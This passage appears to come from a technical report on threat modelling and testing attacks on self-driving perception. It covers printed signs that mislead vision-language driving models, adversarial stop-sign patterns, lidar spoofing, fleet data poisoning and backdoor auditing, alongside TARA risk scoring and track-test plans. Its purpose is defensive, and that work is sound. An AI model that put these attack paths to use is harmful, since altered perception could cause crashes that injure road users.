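CHAI's printed commands, which misled a vision-language model in simulation, have also been tested on a physical vehicle, but only a miniature one in a hallway. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) reports Mobileye's response that such signs would matter only if a car relied entirely on one vision-language-action model. Mobileye said its own cars combine several models with separate safety checks, and gave the example of a majority vote among camera, radar and lidar on whether to brake.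 Such a vote would help if a sign told the car to drive at pedestrians, but less if it sent the car the wrong way down an empty street, where radar and lidar would detect no obstacle. Mobileye says its maps also record how other drivers responded to a sign, which might help on the empty street. An unnamed source at a self-driving company told Ismail that no production car yet lets a vision-language model control its driving alone.

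### What a trial on a real car can show

Trials showed that three of four recent cars remember a sign for at least a minute. Simulations could not have revealed this, because nobody outside the industry knew to build such a memory into the simulator. Trials also show whether a printed pattern still works after passing through a real lens and a manufacturer's unknown image processing, and whether the resulting error affects anything that matters to the driver. McAfee had to search owners' forums and release notes to discover that a misread sign could change the car's speed, an effect that a study of the camera alone would have missed.

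A trial result can also go out of date quickly. Two cars of the same model may run different software, and a manufacturer can change its sign recognition without telling anyone. An attack that works before an update may fail after it, or vice versa. Some weaknesses last much longer, as with the 2016 Teslas, whose owners could not upgrade the hardware.

Selective publication distorts the record further. Suppose thirty separate teams had each run one of the thirty tests on the four cars, and only those whose attacks succeeded had published. Readers would find two papers, each reporting success in three runs out of three, and would not know about the other 28 tests. Something similar may have happened with the early demonstrations, since a team whose stickers have no effect on a Tesla has little reason to publish. One broad trial that includes its failures is therefore better evidence than several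 isolated successes.

Even a clearly successful attack in a vehicle trial is a research demonstration, which neither the AI Incident Database nor Bieringer and colleagues would count as an incident. The people in the car have agreed to the test, someone is ready to brake, and nobody else is on the road.

Conventional car hacking has a longer but similar history. In his keynote abstract for VehicleSec '26, the computer scientist Stefan Savage notes that researchers have spent fifteen years finding serious weaknesses in cars, and have remotely controlled the brakes and steering of unmodified passenger vehicles, yet there is little evidence of similar attacks outside research. André Weimerskirch of the security company Block Harbor writes in his abstract that confirmed incidents are still largely limited to vehicle theft and chip tuning, which means altering a car's electronics to change its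 performance.

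## How to build a threat model from uneven evidence

Car makers have to decide what their vehicles should withstand, although no one has yet confirmed an attack on a vehicle's perception in traffic. They usually do this through threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), a procedure in the standard ISO/SAE 21434. UN Regulation 155 requires them to assess the risks to the whole vehicle. Engineers mostly apply TARA to software, networks and electronics, and attacks on AI are somewhat hard to fit into it.

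### From an asset to a risk value

Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, summarise the procedure and examine how it treats attacks on a vehicle's chips. With an altered stop sign as the example, the steps are:

1. The team identifies assets and the property of each that needs protection. One asset is the list of signs that the perception software passes to the planning module, and the property is the list's integrity.
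2. It describes damage scenarios, meaning harmful consequences for road users. Here, a robotaxi enters a junction without stopping and hits a cyclist.
3. It describes threat scenarios, the ways in which an asset could lose the property. Here, the list omits a stop sign that is really there.
4. It rates the impact of each damage scenario on safety, finances, operation and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe.
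5. It works out attack paths, the sequences of steps that would bring about a threat scenario. Someone prepares a pattern and attaches it to the sign, and the detector misses the sign.
6. It rates the feasibility of each path as very low, low, medium or high.
7. It combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
8. It decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or retain it.

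The sticker appears only in the attack path. Breier and Hou recommend leaving techniques out of the threat scenario so that the team can compare different ways of causing the same loss. They also rate impact by the consequence alone, so a clever laboratory technique that causes only a nuisance is still a minor risk.

If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard suggests using the rating of the most feasible one. In its example matrix, as feasibility rises from very low to high, the risk value rises from 2 to 5 in steps of one for a severe impact and from 1 to 3 for a moderate impact. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) also includes parts of this matrix.

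### Three ways to rate feasibility

The standard does not prescribe a method for rating attack feasibility, but it gives three examples. The simplest is based only on where the attacker has to be. Feasibility is high for an attack over a network, medium for one from an adjacent network, low for one that needs local access, and very low for one that needs physical access.

Another method borrows a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to grade software flaws:

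E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attacker's position, C the attack's complexity, P the privileges it needs and U whether a user has to do something. For physical access, V is 0.20 and the other three terms multiply to at most 0.556, so E cannot exceed 0.91. Any score up to 1.05 counts as very low feasibility. Breier and Hou point out that both methods therefore give every physical attack the lowest rating, whatever the target or its defences.

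Placing a traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet, for example, would be rated barely feasible under both methods because it requires physical access to the vehicle. Yet protesters in San Francisco with no technical skill did it repeatedly.

The remaining method, based on attack potential, adds up points for the effort that an attack requires. More points mean a harder attack.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
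| Time to find the weakness and to develop and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made items 9 |

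A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. This is the only one of the three methods that can distinguish an attack with a cone from one with a precisely timed laser.

### Why a lack of incidents does not lower the rating

None of the five factors measures how often anyone has carried out the attack. itemis' *Attack feasibility*, a software company's glossary entry, says that engineers cannot assign a probability to deliberate attackers as they would to a random fault, because attackers "don't roll dice". On this view, motivated attackers act as soon as they have the means, so engineers should rate the effort an attack requires. According to UL's *Threat Analyses and Risk Assessment in Practice*, from a certification company, the standard also does not cover who the attacker is or what might motivate them.

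An empty incident record therefore does not lower a feasibility rating. The 3/n calculated earlier is an upper bound on how often attacks have succeeded, and it does not measure how much effort the next one would take. But a recorded incident can raise the rating by showing that an attack path works or by making the method public.

This reasoning explains why past frequency is a poor guide, but it leaves out motive. Almost anyone could drop a stone from a motorway bridge, but hardly anyone does. A high rating describes what people could do, so a team that reads it as a forecast will overestimate how often easy attacks that appeal to nobody will happen.

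The team can reasonably consider motive at the end, when it decides how to treat each risk, although *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) describes that decision as resting mainly on impact and feasibility. A company that retains a risk because of an assumption has to record its reasons as a "cybersecurity claim", which it can then monitor. "We know of nobody who wants to do this" is an acceptable claim. It lets the company spend less for now without pretending that the attack is difficult, and it clearly stops holding once the company learns of someone who wants to carry out the attack.

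### What the threat lists add

A team can only rate the threats it has thought of. Annex 5 of UN Regulation 155 lists threats and vulnerabilities that a manufacturer's risk assessment has to consider. The entries Breier and Hou mention are the extraction of cryptographic keys, debugging ports left over from development, and manipulation of electronic hardware. These concern the vehicle's electronics, but they can also expose its AI. An open debugging port, for example, might let a black-box attacker copy the perception model and so gain white-box access. A team that worked only from these entries could miss an altered road sign, because that attack doesn't involve tampering with electronics.

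MITRE's ATLAS fills part of this gap, because a team can use its techniques as steps in attack paths, and its case studies sometimes reveal a motive. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris) discusses eight cases, mostly from ATLAS. In one, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million. None of the eight involves a vehicle, so ATLAS is more useful for working out how attackers gain access to a model than for working out what happens on the road.

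The closest thing to a threat list for AI in vehicles is a set of five hypothetical scenarios from the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and the EU's Joint Research Centre. Dede, Hamon and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, rate each scenario as follows.

| Scenario | Impact | Ease of detection | Spread to other vehicles |
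|---|---|---|---|
| Altered signs or lane markings | Medium to high | Easy to hard | Low |
| Remote break-in that alters the data used for planning | High | Difficult | High |
| Poisoned data about stop signs | High | Easy to difficult | Medium |
| Malicious software update from the maker's servers | High to crucial | Medium | High |
| Jammed sensors and false satellite positions | High to crucial | Medium | High |

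In the poisoning scenario, the attacker exploits the company's own process for correcting mistakes. Vehicles report an ambiguous sign, a human reviewer marks it as harmless, and the next update trains the fleet to ignore it. The attacker then makes real stop signs resemble the harmless one. This requires no access to the company's data store, so a TARA focused on protecting servers could miss it.

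Dede and colleagues do not rate feasibility, and they describe the evidence at the time as theory and controlled experiments. Their "low" rating for the spread of altered signs may be too low. One marked sign affects only the vehicles that pass it, but every robotaxi in a fleet may run the same model, so a pattern that works once could work at other junctions.

### Three threats to a robotaxi

The table applies the points method to a cone on the bonnet, an altered stop sign and a false lidar reading. The ratings are illustrative and assume a first attacker who has to develop the method alone and a robotaxi with no special defence against it. The points are in the same order as in the earlier table: time, expertise, knowledge, window and equipment.

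| Threat | Points | Feasibility | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cone on the bonnet stops the robotaxi | 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | High | Moderate | 3 |
| A pattern on a stop sign hides it from the robotaxi, though people can still read it | 17 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 24 | Low | Severe | 3 |
| A laser removes a pedestrian from the lidar data | 17 + 6 + 0 + 10 + 4 = 37 | Very low | Severe | 2 |

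The cone and the sign get the same risk value for opposite reasons. Anyone can use a cone, but it usually causes only a delay. The sign could kill someone, but an expert might need months to make a pattern that works on an unknown model. The laser operator also has to aim at a moving vehicle, which is why the laser gets ten points for the window of opportunity.

Each result depends heavily on one or two assumptions.

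| Threat | Changed assumption | New points | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | The stopped robotaxi blocks an ambulance, so the impact is severe | 1 | 5 |
| Stop sign | Someone has published a pattern that works, so the attack takes a week | 8 | 5 |
| Lidar | Someone has published a method that works, so the attack takes a week | 21 | 3 |
| Lidar | As above, and robotaxis regularly wait at the same spot, so the window is easy | 12 | 5 |

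For the cone, the team should spend its time on assessing the impact, because the feasibility would stay high even with another 12 points. For the sign, the value depends mainly on whether a working pattern exists. The trials on production cars suggest that published patterns often fail on models they were not designed for, so the lower value is defensible today, but publication of a single working pattern could raise it from 3 to 5. For the lidar attack, publication alone raises the value by one, and the rest of the difference depends on where the vehicle stops.

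The choice of scale also affects the result. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) reports that the general security standard from which the car industry adapted its points gives 10 points to an attack that takes up to six months, while the automotive version gives 17. With 10 points for time, the altered sign would total 17 and move from low to medium feasibility, even though the attack is the same.

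Other analysts would also rate attacks differently. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) assign high risk and medium feasibility to a sticker that makes a model see a vehicle as empty road. They rate feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close. They rate the feasibility of poisoning training data as high because they consider injection easy, whereas Raff and colleagues consider poisoning unrealistic for most companies. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on their own judgement instead of incident data. The survey finding that few systems give outsiders access to training data supports Raff and colleagues, but a fleet that learns from data collected on public roads is more exposed than that finding suggests.

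### When a simpler attack makes a sophisticated one irrelevant

So far the altered sign has had its own row, but someone who wants robotaxis to miss a stop sign could also put a bag over it, which would score about one point. Because the most feasible path sets the rating, a missed stop sign gets high feasibility and a risk value of 5 whether or not anyone designs a pattern.

Breier and Hou call this relationship dominance. One path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and requires no more of the attacker on any of the five factors. They distinguish simpler paths that the maker can remove from those it cannot. If the maker can remove the simpler path, the team should do so and then reassess the sophisticated one, which may now be the easiest left.

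A map that records the position of every stop sign would help against the bag and probably the pattern, while a more robust sign detector would help only against the pattern. The team should therefore start with the map, even if the pattern interests them more.

Dominance holds only if both attacks have the same consequences, which may not be true for a covert attacker. A bag also affects human drivers, who may report it within the hour, while a pattern that people can read through could stay up for weeks and affect only automated vehicles. If the damage scenario is a series of unexplained robotaxi crashes, the bag does not dominate the pattern, so the team has to assess both.

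### Where AI attacks fit badly

The points method has no factor for how reliably an attack works. A pattern that fools one robotaxi in twenty gets the same score as one that fools every robotaxi, unless the team counts the extra attempts as time. Yet how much reliability matters depends on the goal. Someone who wants to harm a particular passenger has one chance in twenty. Someone content with any robotaxi can leave the sign up for 100 approaches, and if these are independent the chance of at least one failure is

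1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The method also doesn't account for the rest of the vehicle. A laser may remove a pedestrian from the lidar data while the camera still detects them. The team could add a step to the attack path in which the attacker also deceives the camera. But that treats the two sensors as separate barriers, and the simulations of agents that combine camera and lidar suggest they may not be.

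The window of opportunity is hard to rate even for ordinary attacks. Breier and Hou cite industry criticism that analysts interpret it very differently, and Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *PSP Framework*, question whether feasibility models from information technology suit vehicles. Breier and Hou's attacker profiles are an owner, a workshop, an unauthorised third party, an analyst with a spare unit, and a remote intruder. None of these quite describes someone who alters a road sign without touching the car.

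Breier and Hou also mention Schröder and Breier's work on machine-learning models in automated driving, which concluded that a single value cannot express the attacker's effort. A team should therefore show the five scores next to the total. It should also record the success rate, the number of vehicles exposed and the software version that each rating assumes.

### The case for planning for the worst

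One school of thought assumes a capable attacker who knows the system. Three of Breier and Hou's rules give this position a practical form, although they wrote them for attacks on chips:

- Rate the effort of a follower who copies a known attack, not that of the person who invented it.
- Treat knowledge of the target as public unless there is evidence that an attacker could not recover it from a spare unit.
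- Give no credit for resistance until the required evidence exists.

The reasoning behind them applies well to vehicles. Vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, and a secret is useful only if it lasts that long. Researchers have already recovered a model by monitoring a hardware connection. Attackers can also adapt. The simulated vehicles that were unaffected by existing stop-sign attacks failed once researchers designed attacks that accounted for the tracker and braking distance. Pavlitska and colleagues also note that a fully automated vehicle has no driver to correct the error.

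A critic could object that this approach leaves a TARA without the useful ranking it is supposed to produce. If every attacker is assumed to have a published method, full knowledge and plenty of time, most threats with severe impact will score 4 or 5. The company then has no basis for choosing between them and may well spend its money on whichever attack was in the news. Breier and Hou accept part of this objection, since they call it economically unrealistic to test every electronic unit against every physical attack.

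Assuming full knowledge can also make a threat model unrealistic, because an attacker with that much access may have easier ways to do harm. Raff and colleagues argue that an attacker with white-box access to a hospital's systems could change the patient's record, which is easier than altering a scan so that a model misdiagnoses it. The same objection applies to attacks that edit a robotaxi's camera images from inside its software.

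### The case for planning for observed attackers

The other school starts from what attackers have done and what they can realistically access. In *Adversarial attacks that matter* (2021), Carlini urged researchers to attack and defend real systems under realistic threat models. In *Crash Course* (2024), Marchiori, Brighente and Conti reviewed 14 evasion attacks relevant to automated vehicles and identified four things that such attacks may require: the model's parameters, its outputs, direct control of its input, or a physical object on the road. They argue that a realistic attacker lacks most of these, because makers guard their models and data, sensors are hard to tamper with, and weather and traffic keep changing. They expect that as automation increases, disrupting a vehicle will become easier, but making it commit a specific error will remain hard. The recorded incidents involving cones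 and blocked cars fit this expectation.

Raff and colleagues add an economic argument. Making a model robust can multiply the computation needed for training by 100 to more than 1,000, and robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Let A be the normal model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that attackers have altered. An ordinary error costs cₙ, and an error caused by an attack costs cₐ. The calculation assumes that every attack on the normal model succeeds and that attacks on the robust model have no effect beyond its usual error rate. The two models are then equally good when

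p · cₐ · (A − z) = (1 − p) · cₙ · z

The left side is the harm from attacks that the robust model prevents, and the right side is the harm from the extra ordinary errors it makes. If both kinds of error do equal harm, this simplifies to z = A · p. In the paper's example, the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so a robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%. Including the cost of training would make the robust model look even worse.

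Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper measures for most organisations, such as limiting who can query a model, checking a random sample of its predictions and adding hand-written rules. They do not dismiss robustness, however, because they expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest option for attackers as companies improve their ordinary security. They say governments, banks and suppliers of models that other companies build on should take these attacks seriously now.

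A threat model based on the known cases of interference, however, would cover protesters and vandals but leave out covert attackers. One of the paper's own cases also provides an argument against applying its general advice to cars. Researchers studied an antivirus product until they found a way past its model, and Raff and colleagues regard robust methods as one of the few workable defences in that case because anyone could obtain the product. An attacker could likewise buy a car with driver assistance and study it.

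### Does it matter that lives are at stake?

The equation depends on the ratio of cₐ to cₙ, so a fatal outcome alone does not justify favouring the worst case. In a vehicle both values are high, because a missed stop sign can kill a cyclist whether the cause was snow or a sticker. A bank is in a different position, since it can often recover money lent by mistake but not money that a fraudster has moved abroad.

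Suppose a normal sign detector is 95% accurate and a robust one is 94% accurate. The table gives the share of signs that attackers would have to alter for the robust detector to prevent more harm than it causes.

| Cost of an attack error compared with an ordinary one | Share of signs altered at break-even |
|---|---|
| The same | 1 in 95 |
| 100 times as high | About 1 in 9,400 |
| 1,000 times as high | About 1 in 94,000 |

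An attack error may well be worse than an ordinary one, because the attacker can choose the most dangerous junction and repeat the attack. But nobody has measured the share of altered signs, and nothing in the incident record suggests that it approaches even the lowest of these figures. If the loss of accuracy is real, a robust detector could kill more people through ordinary mistakes than it saves from attackers. (The sum is crude, because a tracker would absorb some of both kinds of error.)

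Safety-critical use strengthens the case for defences that don't reduce accuracy. A map that contains the stop sign, a rule that slows the vehicle at any junction where the sensors disagree, or a tracker that remembers signs will also help with glare, snow and missing signs. Such measures can be worth adopting even if no attacker ever appears, so the two schools have little reason to disagree about them. Their dispute matters most for defences that work only against attackers and make ordinary driving worse. Before adopting one of those, the company needs some evidence that attackers exist or that the attack has become cheap.

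A reasonable compromise is to use the worst case to decide which consequences the vehicle must survive, and the observed attackers to decide what to fix first. The company would then need to know what happens if its sign detector fails completely, whatever the cause, but would not need to train the detector against every published adversarial pattern.

### What each kind of evidence can set

Much of the confusion in this field comes from using one kind of evidence to answer a question that belongs to another.

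| Evidence | What it can set | What it cannot set |
|---|---|---|
| Incident records and known interference | Motives and cheap methods | The number of covert attacks |
| Surveys of practitioners | The access that outsiders have to models, data and inputs | Whether anyone uses that access |
| Experiments on single models | Whether an attack path exists, and the time, expertise and equipment it takes | The effect on driving |
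| Closed-loop simulations and vehicle trials | The effect on driving, and how reliably it occurs | Whether anyone wants to cause it |
| Threat lists and scenarios | Which threats to consider | Feasibility or frequency |

If a research team took five months to develop an attack, that is a fair estimate of how long the first attacker would need, but someone copying the attack may need only a day. A failed experiment is evidence only about the attack, sensor and software version tested. It lowers the rating of one attack path, but another path may still lead to the same missed sign.

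Breier and Hou also suggest how much evidence a team should demand before it relies on a vehicle's resistance to attack. For minor risks, a recorded argument is enough. For more serious risks, the supplier must provide a summary of an independent or in-house evaluation. For the most serious, the team needs test results from representative hardware that it can examine itself. This last requirement applies when the impact is major or severe and the attack affects more than one vehicle, or when someone has published an attack on a comparable component.

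This scheme was designed for chips and fits perception only loosely, but it gives sensible results. A cone has a moderate impact on one car, so an argument is enough. A stop-sign pattern could work on every car that runs the same model, so the company should test it. A laser affects one vehicle at a time and would normally need only a supplier's evaluation, but the published attacks on lidar raise the requirement to a test if they cover a similar sensor. Until the team has that evidence, it rates the attack as if the vehicle had no special resistance.

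### When to revise the model

Any software update can put a threat model for AI out of date. Dede and colleagues recommend assessing models throughout their life and running the same situations before and after each update. Breier and Hou reopen a decision when the vehicle's design or the assumed attackers change, when the vehicle gains a new secret or security decision to protect, or when someone publishes an attack on a component family that it uses. For attacks on perception, the equivalent signs would be:

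- a published attack that works on the same sensor, or that transfers to production models which its designers had never seen;
- a leak or theft of the model, its training data or a prototype vehicle;
- a new perception model, a change of sensors or the removal of a map check;
- a move from supervised to driverless operation, or into an area with faster traffic;
- several unexplained failures at one sign or junction within a short time;
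- a confirmed attack on any maker's vehicle, or a credible threat from a group with a reason to carry one out;
- a sharp fall in the price of the necessary equipment.

The team should revise the time and expertise scores on the day it learns of a published attack. A cluster of failures at a sign is weaker evidence, so someone should inspect the sign before the team changes any scores. The team can also lower a rating, for instance when a test on the current software shows that a published pattern no longer works, but it should record the software version and recheck the rating after the next update.

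## How to test attacks on vehicle perception and control

After using a threat model to decide which attacks deserve attention, a team has to find out what those attacks do to its vehicle. Fernández Llorca and colleagues argue that the lack of real incidents makes this harder because it leaves researchers with few realistic threat models. Auditors therefore struggle to choose relevant tests or to judge how an attack on one component would affect the whole vehicle.

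Attack patterns are hard to choose, but one of the most useful tests requires no knowledge of attackers. Engineers can delete a stop sign from the detector's output in a simulator and see whether the vehicle stops anyway. If it does, perhaps because the sign is on its map, patterns that hide signs are a minor concern. If it drives on, the engineers can restore the sign at different distances to learn how long an attacker would have to hide it. Wong and colleagues did a similar test with steering. They replaced the model's predicted direction with a constant left turn, and the vehicle stayed in its lane because hand-written rules overrode the model.

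### What an audit should cover

Fernández Llorca and colleagues propose security audits of a vehicle's AI before release, and again after a major update or an advance in attack methods. The auditor would examine how the developer designed the model and used its data, how robust the model is within the larger system, and whether its defences work. They also recommend checking for leaks of users' personal data, but would let the manufacturer decide whether to test for theft of the model.

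They recommend white-box access, so that the auditor can search for the worst case instead of relying on chance to find it. Because manufacturers keep their models secret, the auditor would have to be a trusted, independent third party with confidential access.

Even a test with white-box access can miss a model's weaknesses. An attack that relies on gradients may fail because the model's gradients are uninformative, even though a cruder attack would succeed. Testers can help expose this problem by increasing the size of the changes to the input. Larger changes should make the attack succeed more often, and very large ones should reduce the model to guessing. If either doesn't happen, the attack code is probably faulty and the model's good score is little evidence of robustness.

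The audit should include both targeted and untargeted attacks. Targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong output, are harder to carry out but can be more dangerous. Approaching a junction, a car that detects no sign may still slow down, but one that detects a higher speed limit may accelerate.

Auditors must also decide when to stop searching. If they divide a sign into a grid of 100 squares and allow each square to be black, white or unchanged, there are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible patterns, far too many to try. Fernández Llorca and colleagues therefore recommend weighing run time against the chance of finding a weakness, and documenting the choice. Two audits that both found nothing are hard to compare if one ran for an hour and the other for a month.

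Backdoors need separate checks because ordinary accuracy tests miss them. No known method can reliably show that a model is free of them, so Fernández Llorca and colleagues suggest using several detection methods that rest on different assumptions. For example, a tool that searches for suspicious image patterns would probably miss the backdoor described earlier, which was triggered by another car's speed and position. Auditors should also examine where the training data and any pre-trained models came from, since a clean result shows only that these methods found nothing.

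### Limits on what the attacker may change

Every test needs a limit on the attacker's changes, because otherwise the tester could simply paint over a road sign. Researchers often set this limit in pixels, which suits road scenes poorly because an object covers more pixels as the camera gets closer. For example, if a camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a sticker 15 cm square has an image width in pixels of 2,000 × 0.15 / distance in metres. It covers about 6 × 6 = 36 pixels at 50 metres and 30 × 30 = 900 pixels at 10 metres. An L₀ limit of 100 changed pixels would therefore allow the sticker at 50 metres but forbid the same sticker at 10 metres.

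An L∞ limit is no better. It allows faint changes that nobody beside a road could make, and it may forbid a small strip of black tape on a white background because a few pixels change completely, even if every driver can still read the sign.

Dede and colleagues show how much the limit on an attacker's changes matters with two attacks on a sign detector they had trained. When they allowed changes throughout the digital image, the detector reported more than 100 signs in a scene that contained two. When they allowed only sticker-like changes on a sign, it misclassified "keep right" as "priority road". Malware inside the vehicle could produce the first result, but a roadside attacker could realistically attempt only the second. The researchers tested both attacks on still images, so they did not measure any effect on driving.

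Physical limits would describe a roadside attacker better. For an altered sign, they could include:

- the share of the sign's face that the attacker may cover;
- colours and details that an ordinary printer can reproduce;
- the range of distances, angles and lighting in which the same pattern has to work;
- the time and equipment the attacker has at the sign;
- a reading test, in which most people shown the sign for one second still recognise it.

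Wong and colleagues adjusted each patch for its size and angle in the camera image, and penalised colours that would be hard to print and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Attacks on other sensors need different limits. For lidar, Fernández Llorca and colleagues suggest restricting the attacker to adding a consistent object, because arbitrary changes to individual measurements might not match anything that could exist on a road.

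### Gaps in attack libraries

Auditors can save time by using software libraries of published attacks. Fernández Llorca and colleagues compared ten of these libraries in December 2023. Five included evasion attacks. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) had 41, and the other four had between 6 and 17 each. Only ART and one other of the five clearly supported data other than images. Four of the ten libraries had shown no activity for more than six months.

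Many of the libraries focus on attacks against image classifiers. A car also has to locate and track a sign, so these attacks may need substantial changes before they are relevant tests. Even fewer ready-made attacks are available for lidar. Auditors can rebuild an attack from a published description, but a mistake in rebuilding it could make the vehicle look more robust than it is.

The 2023 figures indicate the kinds of gap to expect, but any library's contents may have changed since. Before choosing a library, an auditor should check that someone still maintains it and that it reproduces a published result on a known model. Fernández Llorca and colleagues found no guidance on diagnosing failed backdoor detection tests comparable to the guidance for evasion attacks.

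### From a model to a vehicle in service

Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe two possible orders for testing a system with several AI components. Engineers can test each component and then combine them, which makes faults easier to locate. Or they can test the entire system first and examine components only when it fails, which avoids spending months on errors that never affect driving. Deleting the sign in simulation before designing any patterns has some of both advantages. The team can then work through five stages.

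| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Which patterns cause errors, and at what distances | Tracking, other sensors and braking | The team has measured errors over the whole approach |
| Closed-loop simulation | Whether the errors change how the vehicle drives | Real lenses, printed colours and delays | Results hold when lighting and detection rates vary within measured ranges |
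| Hardware bench | Delays and the effect of the real camera's image processing | Vehicle movement and full sunlight | The team can explain any differences from the simulation |
| Closed track | The effect on a real vehicle with all its sensors | Rare conditions and dense traffic | The vehicle meets the pass criteria with no unexplained failures |
| Monitored service | Ordinary errors and false alarms in traffic | Attacks that nobody attempts or recognises | Monitoring continues, and updates send the vehicle back to earlier stages |

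The team should also track-test a few patterns that performed badly on the model alone. This takes little extra effort and helps check whether the rankings from earlier stages were correct. In the trials on production cars, the attack with the best published record failed every time, while the one with the worst record fooled a car.

The team also needs to check the simulation against reality, for example by filming a printed sign at measured distances and comparing the real detection rates with the simulated ones. The simulator will exaggerate the attack if it makes printed colours too vivid, and it may make a dangerous pattern look harmless if it blurs them too much.

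On the hardware bench, a real camera views a screen or printed sign while the vehicle's own computer runs the software. This is the first stage that reliably shows whether a defence is fast enough. Nguyen and colleagues gave their miniature vehicles 33 milliseconds to process each image and 100 milliseconds to get from image to motor command. A car at 30 mph travels about 1.3 metres in 100 milliseconds, so a defence that doubled that delay would add about 1.3 metres to the car's stopping distance.

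Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe equipment for track tests that measures a vehicle's position to within a centimetre, robots that operate the controls, and dummy pedestrians and cyclists on platforms that a car can safely drive over. A team can therefore let a test continue to a simulated collision without endangering anybody. It cannot do this on a public road, where an altered sign could also fool vehicles that are not part of the test. Once vehicles are in service, the team should watch for disagreements between cameras and maps, sudden changes in how vehicles read a sign, and repeated failures at one location.

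### Measuring what the vehicle does

A lower detection rate is useful for diagnosis, but the final result should describe driving.

| Measure | What to record | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Number, object struck and impact speed | A short test may contain none by chance |
| Rule violations | For example, crossing a stop line without stopping | A violation at an empty junction can hide a serious danger |
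| Minimum time to collision | The lowest value during each run | There is no value if no other road user is present |
| Unneeded braking | Braking above a set force with no reason to brake | The danger depends on who is following |
| Recovery | Time taken to reach a safe stop, and where it happens | Stopping the vehicle may be the attacker's goal |

Time to collision is how long it would take two road users to collide if neither changed speed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, defines it for vehicles on the same path as the distance between them divided by their closing speed. A car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle 20 metres ahead has a time to collision of two seconds. When a car's path crosses another road user's, it is the car's distance from the other road user's line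 of travel divided by the car's own speed.

The regulation also defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. This is a useful target for recovery, but a robotaxi that stops in the middle of a junction shouldn't get full marks just for stopping, so the team should record whether it blocks traffic and how long it takes to continue or get help.

Each measure needs a comparison without the attack. Suppose a vehicle runs an altered stop sign in 6 of 300 tests and an unaltered one in 5 of 300. The vehicle has a serious problem, but there is little evidence that the alteration caused it. Wong and colleagues compared their patches with both an empty scene and a patch of random noise. The noise patch helps separate the effect of the designed pattern from the effect of covering something up. If both kinds of patch make a car miss a sign, ordinary dirt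 may do so too.

### A test plan for an altered stop sign

The following plan is for testing a robotaxi against a black-box attacker who can alter only the face of one sign. The numbers are illustrative, and a team should adapt them to its own vehicle and roads.

| Part of the test | Choice |
|---|---|
| Attack patterns | Four printed patterns designed on substitute models, and one plain strip of tape |
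| Physical limit | At most 20% of the sign covered, with at least 95% of human viewers still reading "stop" |
| Comparisons | The unaltered sign, and a random patch of the same size |
| Distance | Approach begins 120 metres away, with detections recorded every 5 metres |
| Speeds | 15, 25 and 35 mph |
| Lighting | Midday sun, low sun behind the sign, overcast, and night with headlights |
| Simulated repetitions | 25 at each combination of speed and lighting, or 300 for each version of the sign |
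| Other road users | A car following behind, and a cyclist who emerges just after the robotaxi should have stopped |

With five patterns and two comparisons, the simulation takes 2,100 runs. The sign is absent from the vehicle's map, as a newly installed one might be, so the map cannot compensate for a failure to perceive the sign. A shorter series of runs with the sign on the map would show how much protection the map adds.

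The plan covers several speeds because a slow approach can help or hinder the attacker, depending on how the car remembers signs. The team must also clear the vehicle's memory before each run. Otherwise, a car that saw the unaltered sign in one run might stop for the altered sign in the next because it remembered the location. Randomising the order of the runs would reduce other carry-over effects.

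The repeated runs also have to differ in realistic ways, such as in the car's position in its lane, the angle of the sign and the timing of traffic. If the simulator always produces the same result from the same settings, 25 runs with those settings provide no more evidence than one.

The team should set the pass criteria before it sees any results. For each altered sign, they could be:

- no collisions and no crossing of the stop line without stopping in 300 runs;
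- a minimum time to collision of at least 1.5 seconds with the cyclist and with the following car;
- hard braking no more than one percentage point more frequent than with the unaltered sign;
- after any emergency stop, a stationary position outside the junction and a request for help within 10 seconds.

The vehicle must also meet the safety criteria with the unaltered sign. If it doesn't, the team should fix that problem before drawing conclusions about the attack.

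On the track, the team could test the two strongest patterns and both comparisons at 15 and 35 mph, in midday sun, low sun and darkness. Ten repetitions under each set of conditions would give 60 runs for each version of the sign and 240 in total. At six minutes a run, that is 24 hours of driving. Low sun might last only an hour a day, so the 80 low-sun runs alone would take about eight days. Testing a few weak patterns from the earlier stages would add more runs, so the team might try each of those only a handful of times.

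### What 300 clean runs mean

If 300 independent simulation runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. With 60 such runs on the track, the bound is about 4.9%. Both are calculated in the same way as the earlier bounds on unrecorded attacks.

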